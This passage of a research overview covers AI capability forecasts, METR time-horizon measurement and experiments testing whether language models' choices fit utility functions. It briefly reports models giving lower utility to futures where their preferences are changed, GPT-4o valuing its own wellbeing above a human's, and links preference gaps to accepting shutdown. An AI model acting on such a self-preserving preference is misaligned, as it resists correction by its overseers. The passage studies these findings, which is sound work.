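| Run the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

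All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods aren't independent, since most of them rely on data from one company. The group's earlier model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's report implies, which suggests that the model left out something important, though Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know what. Even if the forecast is right, it only concerns how much research AI can do. A system could replace a company's researchers and still have preferences that change whenever somebody rephrases a question.

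### How METR measures time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, and the AI is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

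P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at half of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), also from METR, used a larger set of 228 tasks and found faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

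Models then became too capable for the existing tasks to measure well. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the update's main results are that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

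The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the timings could more than double or halve a model's horizon. A steady doubling time doesn't mean each doubling is an equally large improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

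This is strong evidence of rapid growth in software work, and it also supports the premise about planning. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complex system and each repair reveals a new problem, so METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. An agent that forgot its aim halfway through a week's work would usually fail, so a longer horizon implies some ability to keep pursuing a goal. However, METR supplies a new goal with each task, so we can't infer from time horizons whether the agent has any goal that lasts from one task to the next.

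### Prediction and computing power

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point, the model assigns a probability p to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log p, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and 1.39 for 1/4.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published log-perplexity figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All 13 models predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

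One explanation for the recent speedup in capability growth is that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the recent growth is mostly catching up, and the faster pace won't last. A few months of data from one company can't settle which explanation is right, but gw's is a good reason not to extrapolate the faster pace very far.

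Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note about two general indices of AI capability, neither of which shows the same break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of thought. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration when companies began training models to reason at length, but it didn't appear on one of the group's four measures, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools.

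Of these measurements, pretraining loss is the closest to the theory of AIXI, which relies on ideal prediction. But even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next, and we don't know how far above that minimum today's models are. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. So a falling loss is evidence of better prediction, and only indirectly of better choices.

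Computing power is easier to forecast than capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware has grown roughly 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Each dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did a year before, and better algorithms let developers do about 3 times as much with the same chips. Together these factors multiply to about 11, which they round down to a tenfold increase in "effective compute" each year. They don't know how this translates into capability. If each equal improvement needs ten times as much computing as the last, capability improves only at a steady rate even when computing grows exponentially.

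### How well the gains carry over to real work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, which makes them tidier than most jobs. AI agents do substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. The November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

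The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid human professionals to complete. Judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

Progress from such a low starting point looks smaller when measured by the failure rate, which is the distance from perfect performance. If a later agent succeeded on 40% of projects, its success rate would be 16 times as high, but its failure rate would have fallen only from 97.5% to 60%, or by about 38%.

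Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, and argues that the forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Extending METR's results to 1 September 2026 gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which would be about 12 minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the gap is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

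Some of this gap may come from the records. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible or badly described, no AI could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam discusses this problem, and other evidence is consistent with his. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. So far, AI has improved much more at pursuing goals that people have chosen and defined than at deciding what is worth doing.

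### Why growth reduces errors without removing them

Suppose an agent has to complete a series of steps, one mistake ruins the task, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 69-step task about half the time. To do the same on a 690-step task, it needs about 99.9% per step. The table gives the longest task, in steps, that an agent can complete at three success rates.

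| Errors per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 690 | about 220 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | about 2,200 | 100 |

In this model, doubling the time horizon requires halving the error rate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the error rate halves just as often, which partly supports the premise that more capable systems are closer to the ideal. But the error rate never reaches zero, and people will give better agents longer tasks. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps still fails half the time on a task of 6,900 steps.

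Real agents can often notice a mistake and correct it. An agent that makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred but corrects nine out of ten mistakes does about as well as one that makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand and corrects none. METR attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and this ability to adapt to mistakes. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent makes fewer mistakes in the first place.

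### The cost of finding the best action

A perfect rational agent also has to find the best plan available. If it knows nothing about the problem in advance, it can be sure of finding that plan only by checking every one. With ten options at each step, there are a hundred plans of two steps and a million plans of six, and each further step requires ten times as much computing. If computing power doubles every nine months, it grows tenfold in about 30 months, so ten years of growth would let the agent check plans four steps longer. Even if all of the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute went into this search, the agent would gain only one step a year.

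But nobody builds AI systems to search exhaustively. Genewein and colleagues point out that exhaustive search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. A system can learn which options deserve attention and estimate how good a position is without following it to the end. Suppose a learned shortcut reduces the ten options at each step to the two most promising. A computer that can check a million plans can then look about 20 steps ahead instead of 6, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Looking one step further takes only one more doubling of computing power, or nine months.

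The computation needed to search every plan grows exponentially, but this need not keep AI weak. People can't check every plan either, so a system only needs better shortcuts than theirs to surpass them. As Yudkowsky argued, it may even look faultless to them.

But the shortcuts that make the system capable also prevent it from being ideal. Suppose that at each step the shortcut has a 99% chance of keeping the option that belongs to the best plan. Over 20 steps, the chance of keeping the whole plan is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the system misses the best plan about 18% of the time. More computing won't help unless the system considers more options or learns a better shortcut. Accepting this loss would often be the right choice under bounded optimality, the standard of running the best program the hardware allows. Observers could predict that such a system will outperform people at many tasks,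 but they couldn't assume that it has no exploitable flaws.

### What average scores hide

A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest. METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes at the time, fell between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the others. So the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI, and the calculation that assumes the same chance of error at every step is a simplification.

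METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. That is reasonable, but it is still a guess about the level of reliability at which the difference between a very good agent and an ideal one would begin to show.

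Average scores also don't show how consistent a model is. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, and testers then ask it each question five times in slightly different words. If its errors always fall on the same 3% of questions, it will answer the other 97% correctly all five times. If its errors are independent, that figure falls to about 86%, since 0.97⁵ is 0.859.

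A perfect rational agent would give the same answer to a question however it was worded. If two models both score 97% on a single try, but one makes consistent errors and the other makes independent errors, only the first meets that condition.

An average can also hide how uneven a system's abilities are. Faisal reports that models that can finish a week's worth of human work still do worse than people on tasks that require judgement.

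An average score also does not show how serious an agent's mistakes are. Suppose two agents each complete 97% of their tasks, but when they fail, one reports that it is stuck and someone loses an hour, while the other deletes a customer's records. They have the same score, but the second agent can be expected to do much more harm, and its behaviour is further from what its users want.

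## Experiments on whether language models' choices fit a utility function

A model can score 97% on a test and still contradict itself when someone rewords the questions, so some researchers measure the consistency of its choices directly. In their main method, utility elicitation, they fit a utility function to a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes. A close fit would show that the model has the consistent preferences of a perfect rational agent, at least for the questions in the experiment. A large study in February 2025 found a close fit, which was closer in more capable models. In 2026, several groups asked different kinds of questions and found many more inconsistencies.

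### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They gave a language model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with a single letter. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the two outcomes, because a model may favour one letter regardless of which outcome it labels.

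For each pair, this gives the share of answers in which the model chose one outcome over the other. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, converts these shares into utilities. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). Each time the question comes up, the two outcomes get fresh draws, and the higher one wins. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

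P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the square root of the summed variances is 1, and Φ(1) gives an 84% chance of choosing the better option. If each variance is 2, the same difference in means gives only a 69% chance. A perfect rational agent would have no variance and always choose the better option.

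A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the observed ones. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on pairs that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. They then checked the fitted utilities against pairs they had left out. The utilities can fail this check. For example, if x's mean utility is 1 higher than y's, y's is 1 higher than z's, and all the variances are 0.5, the model should choose x over z about 98% of the time. If it usually chooses z over x, while still usually choosing x over y and y over z, no set of means can fit all three preferences.

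### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ranked them by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The more capable models had clearer preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. They also had fewer circular preferences, which appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes in the largest models.

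Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight ways to answer the three questions about a triple are circular. Even a model whose average preferences are consistent will produce some cycles by chance. In the example with x, y and z, three separate answers form a cycle about 4% of the time. A rate below 1% is therefore good evidence that these models rank the outcomes consistently and with little noise, but a perfectly rational agent would produce no cycles. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 cycles, though many of them probably involve outcomes that the model values almost equally.

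The choices of more capable models also came closer to fitting expected utility theory. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of many lotteries, such as a coin toss between $0 and $100, with the average utility of their outcomes, and the gap shrank as capability rose. The same happened when they didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average over the possible candidates.

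A simple linear formula applied to a large model's internal activity could also predict its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the information needed to predict the choices is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it to choose. The model may only behave as if it were computing with a utility function.

More capable models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, as Omohundro would expect of an ideal rational agent. But they were more averse to gaining power through coercion, which doesn't fit a drive to acquire resources by any available means. Both findings come from answers to hypothetical questions, so separate experiments are needed to test whether such preferences guide action.

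### Testing the axioms one at a time

A model's choices can fit a utility function well overall and still violate particular axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests each of the four axioms separately and lets models answer A, B or "Indifferent".

- **Completeness:** They offered, for example, $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then reversed the order. A model failed if its choice changed or it couldn't decide.
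- **Transitivity:** They asked about all three pairs in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result.
- **Continuity:** They offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
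- **Independence:** They checked whether a model that preferred $30 to $20 still did so when each option also had a 33% chance of paying $10 instead.

Across several model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail to meet even the basic requirements of rationality.

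The tests of continuity and independence are weaker evidence about preferences than they look, because the prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain. That instruction makes the continuity question arithmetic, because the gamble is worth more than $20 once the chance of $30 passes 50%. It isn't surprising that a chain of thought helps with this. The questions about completeness and transitivity often didn't specify a goal, so they are better evidence of whether the model has consistent preferences of its own.

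Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, also found that reasoning usually helps, using a test that can't be passed by arithmetic alone. But Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve non-reasoning models choose between investments described by expected return and risk. The models scored at or near perfect on transitivity and continuity, and they reliably rejected investments with a lower return and a higher risk.

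Buchanan and Foster could do this precisely because a language model gives every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a numerical score. If option i has score uᵢ, the model chooses it with probability:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ), summed over all tokens j

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. With two options, a gap of 1 between the scores gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, and 88% at 0.5. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to infer people's hidden utilities from their choices. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for models whose internal workings are public, and they estimated the scores for the others by asking each question many times.

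Fitting the formula is not by itself evidence of preferences, because the formula also fits a model that always favours the option labelled A. The scores are evidence of preferences if they follow the returns and risks and stay the same when irrelevant details change. In this experiment, they followed the returns and risks closely. This is a much easier test than ranking kayaks against poverty, since each investment has only two numbers to compare.

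### Making an option steadily better

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes might not extend to new ones. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by changing one feature of an outcome in seven steps from worst to best, such as making a recession gradually milder. They made 100 of these seven-step series, mostly from outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, and compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers a mild recession to some statement, it should also prefer an even milder one. The share of trials in which it chooses the outcome over a given statement should therefore never fall from one step to the next.

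Each model produced 3,000 of these seven-point curves. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell and the percentage in which a statistical test detected an upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, no reasoning | Never fell, with reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
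| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. The inconsistency appeared only when they compared the steps with other statements. At worst, this creates a cycle, in which a model prefers the milder recession to the original, the original to some other statement, and that statement to the milder recession.

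Many of the failures are probably less serious than that, because a curve fails even if it only dips from 50% to 48% at a single step. Across all 16 versions of the models, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, which is about the rate you would get from six independent comparisons with an 8% chance of a dip at each. For the average model, the best-fitting curve that never falls also accounted for about 93% of the variation in answers. So the models mostly respond to improvements in the right direction, but not reliably enough to fit an exact utility function.

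The test can also be too easy. If a model always prefers a statement about saving many lives to every step of a ladder about personal finances, the curve stays at zero and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was unusually flat. In all six models in the table, reasoning made upward trends less common, even where it raised the share of curves that passed. Part of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from more one-sided choices, which make a dip less likely.

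Size was a poor guide to consistency. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) may make the small model more consistent. Their results needn't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who included some very weak models. Consistency could improve greatly between a very weak model and a competent one, then depend more on training than on size.

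Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human reviewers picked out 35 that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each step was better than the one before. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed. The "correct" order is therefore one that GPT-5.5 accepts, and Claude Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage on ladders it wrote. The use of these models to prepare the ladders can't explain most of the results, since the GPT-5.4 models did rather badly on ladders that a closely related model had approved. But some neighbouring steps may still be too similar to distinguish, in which case a dip between them wouldn't be a real inconsistency.

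Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning, an average of 89% of the curves about life and species passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think this gap may reflect disagreement in the text the models learned from. The evidence for the gap is weak because there were only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

### Answers that depend on the order

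Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they treat a model that changes its answer when the options are swapped. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, and picked whichever was labelled A. When the amount was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it chose the car in both. They concluded that GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000, and picked A because it had to pick something. Averaging over the two orders gives each option half the wins, and therefore the same utility.

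This averaging made the utility functions fit much better across many models, which Mazeika and colleagues take as strong evidence that order effects reflect indifference. The better fit is some evidence of that, but removing a bias towards one letter would improve the fit whatever caused the bias. Tak and colleagues would count the same pair of answers as a violation of completeness, because GPT-4o didn't say it was indifferent. So the same behaviour can raise a model's score in one experiment and lower it in another.

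Buchanan and Foster measured the effect separately. They gave a model the same investment twice, labelled A and B, and checked whether it chose each with 50% probability. In another test, they added a clearly worse investment, C, to a choice between A and B. If a model chooses A three times as often as B, it should still do so after C is added, for example with probabilities of 72%, 24% and 4%. The models did worst on these two tests. Their rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences changed with how the options were presented, which altered their choices when two options were close.

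Averaging is reasonable for finding out what a model tends to value, but less so for predicting whether anyone could exploit it, because a real system gets the options in one order at a time. If GPT-4o responded to actual trades as it did to these questions, a trader who controlled the labels could get it to pay a small fee to swap a car for $3,000 and another to swap back.

Forced choice also makes it hard to detect preferential gaps, where an agent still has no preference between two options after one is slightly improved. To distinguish a gap from indifference, one could offer GPT-4o the car or $3,001, then $3,100, and so on. An indifferent agent would take the money as soon as it exceeded $3,000, while an agent with a gap might keep picking option A over a wide range of amounts. The published example goes from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000, so it fits either explanation.

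The Thurstonian model can't settle this, because it has no separate way to represent a gap. If a language model splits its choices evenly between the car and any amount from $2,000 to $5,000, the fitting procedure can treat the gap as noise by giving the car a large variance. The Thurstonian model could therefore fit well even if the language model is the kind of agent Thornley described, which avoids sure losses without having complete preferences.

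### Two ways of asking for a price

If a model has a single utility function, it should answer different questions about the same options consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a person's tastes to a model, then asked it to estimate the most the person would pay for one item. Separately, they gave it two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them.

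Suppose the model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and that the tickets cost $300 and $350. The flights are worth $100 and $150 more to the person than they cost, so the price of the second could rise by $50 before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers $90 when asked directly how much that price could rise, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

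Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, repeating each question 15 times, and compared the average answers so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency. No model's answers fitted a single set of values. The two types of question gave significantly different results in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, the answers clearly favoured opposite options. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels.

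The models were predicting somebody else's preferences, so these results don't directly concern their own. The test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the person, which wouldn't be true for someone on a tight budget. People give inconsistent answers to questions about prices too, and Ford and colleagues didn't run the test on people for comparison. But an AI agent that shops for someone has to make this kind of estimate, and its choice could depend on which question its software uses.

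Tak and colleagues found a more easily exploitable inconsistency about prices. People usually want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, did the opposite and gave selling prices below its buying prices. An agent that would buy a mug for $12 and sell it for $10 loses $2 to a trader each time it does both. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to set generous prices.

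### Risk, ambiguity and time

The studies also found different attitudes to risk. Without being told to maximise money, Qwen3-4B took a gamble almost exactly when its expected payout was higher than the sure amount. But all twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study were averse to risk. In that study, an investment's value is V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. For example, an agent prefers an investment with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% to one with 5% and 10% only if its β is below about 1.67.

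Neither attitude is irrational, since the axioms allow any consistent attitude to risk. The difference may come from the questions. A gamble with stated dollar amounts looks like a problem with a right answer, and Qwen3-4B could work through it before answering, whereas the other models had to choose an investment immediately. The difference suggests that a model has no single attitude to risk that researchers could measure in one experiment and rely on in another.

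Under ambiguity, unlike risk, the probabilities are unknown. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds, for the same prize, and it strongly preferred the known odds. One such choice can be rational. If an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, an agent might prefer a coin toss to a bet on red because it thinks most of the balls are black. But if it also prefers the toss to a bet on black, no single probability of drawing red fits both choices. That would violate Savage's axioms, though not the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which don't apply to unknown odds.

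Mazeika and colleagues also tested choices over time by offering models $1,000 now or a different amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. A time-consistent agent discounts exponentially, so each extra month reduces the value of money by the same proportion. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve much better, where each extra month reduces the value by a smaller proportion than the last. Hyperbolic curves also fitted more capable models better than weaker ones. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that such a curve leaves considerable weight on the distant future, but it can also make an agent reverse its plans as time passes.

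Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1n when it has to wait n months.

| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,150 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now or $1,150 in 2 months | $1,000 | $958 |
| $1,000 in 24 months or $1,150 in 26 months | $294 | $319 |

Today the agent prefers to wait for the larger amount in the distant case, but two years later it faces the first choice and wants the smaller amount at once. It might pay to lock in its plan and later pay to escape from it. The experiment compared only immediate with delayed money, so it didn't show a model reversing a plan. The shape of the curve implies that a model would do so if it applied the same curve at each later date. This is one respect in which more capable models moved away from the ideal. Small models can also fail more simply. In Tak and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer waits, while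 the larger Qwen3-8B required more, as expected.

A model's preferences can also depend on the role it is playing. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to respond as a frightened person, it almost never gambled, and when they told it to be angry, it accepted more gambles with poor odds. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. Its preferences might therefore be fairly consistent within each role but differ between roles.

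### Training models towards the axioms

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes training models to be more consistent using representation theorems similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, some of which cover stated probabilities as well as choices. Developers would give the model artificially generated choices, calculate how far its answers depart from the axioms, and penalise it accordingly. They wouldn't need people to label the right answers.

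For probabilities, the penalty measures how much a bettor could win for certain. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and always pay $1, so a bettor who sells both to the model wins 10 cents whether or not it rains. Andrews scales the bets to half of each ticket, so that the two possible payouts add up to $1, which gives a penalty of 0.05. The penalty would be zero if the two probabilities added up to 100%.

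For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about choices within a budget. Suppose a model spends $8 entirely on bananas when apples cost $1 and bananas cost $2, then spends $8 entirely on apples when the prices swap. Each time, it buys four of the more expensive fruit, although its other choice would have cost only $4. No utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit can explain both choices. The penalty depends on how much the model could have saved, and here it is 0.5 because the other choice cost half as much. Another penalty covers beliefs and preferences together, since a model could have consistent probabilities and consistent tastes but fail to combine them when it chooses.

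An advantage of this approach is that if a model's answers pass, no other test of those answers can show that they are irrational by the same standard. But a pass covers only the questions in the sample. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways, so that the penalty also applies when the model's answers change with the wording. He would keep the model in one role for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree. A model trained this way might be consistent as a forecaster and as a financial adviser without having one set of preferences that covers both.

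Andrews doesn't report a training run, so his work doesn't show how well these penalties would perform, but two experiments give some reason to expect success. In one, which Andrews cites, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its probabilities more consistent, although the training didn't target consistency. In the other, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. Neither experiment shows that these effects would extend to every kind of choice an AI agent makes.

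Obeying the axioms wouldn't make a model's goals good, or even sensible. A forecaster in a desert that gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every day is consistent but wrong. A shopper that always spends half its money on each of two goods passes Afriat's test, whether or not anyone needs those goods. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A utility function can represent those preferences as easily as better ones, and making them more consistent would only make the model apply them more reliably.

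Developers therefore need another way to choose the goals. Mazeika and colleagues tried fine-tuning a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played people with profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that training can move a model's preferences towards a target, but because the votes came from a language model, it doesn't show that the target represents what citizens want.

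Full consistency might also make AI systems less safe. Penalising a model for every departure from utility maximisation would push it to close the preferential gaps that Thornley hopes will make AI systems accept shutdown. Developers who wanted to keep those gaps could not require completeness for every choice.

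## Experiments on whether measured preferences guide behaviour

A perfect rational agent would act on the same utilities whether it was answering a questionnaire, writing an essay or managing money, so utilities measured in one setting would predict its behaviour in others. Mazeika and colleagues made a first check of this in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models open-ended questions and compared the answers with the utilities they had fitted to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes. The largest models named their highest-utility outcome in over 60% of cases. This test still relied on models' answers to questions. In 2026, several groups looked for signs of the same preferences in the work that models do.

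### Offering models outcomes they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas, saving a thousand people of a given religion, or enacting a policy. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted an average of 94% of the remaining choices, so the preferences were very consistent.

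The researchers then told each model that it was entering a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won. Each model wrote one piece for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The tasks were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two pieces in both orders, without seeing which outcome each piece was written for.

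More than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties. In the rest, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. The table compares this result with the control conditions.

| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
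| A request for maximum effort, or no such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Preferred outcome, or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome, or help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort request worked, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. For example, it lengthened the failure reports by about 66 words, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. The result for harmful outcomes, such as funding research into bioweapons, shows that the models didn't simply ignore the sponsor's offer. Larger differences in utility didn't reliably help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

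### Why the offers might have failed

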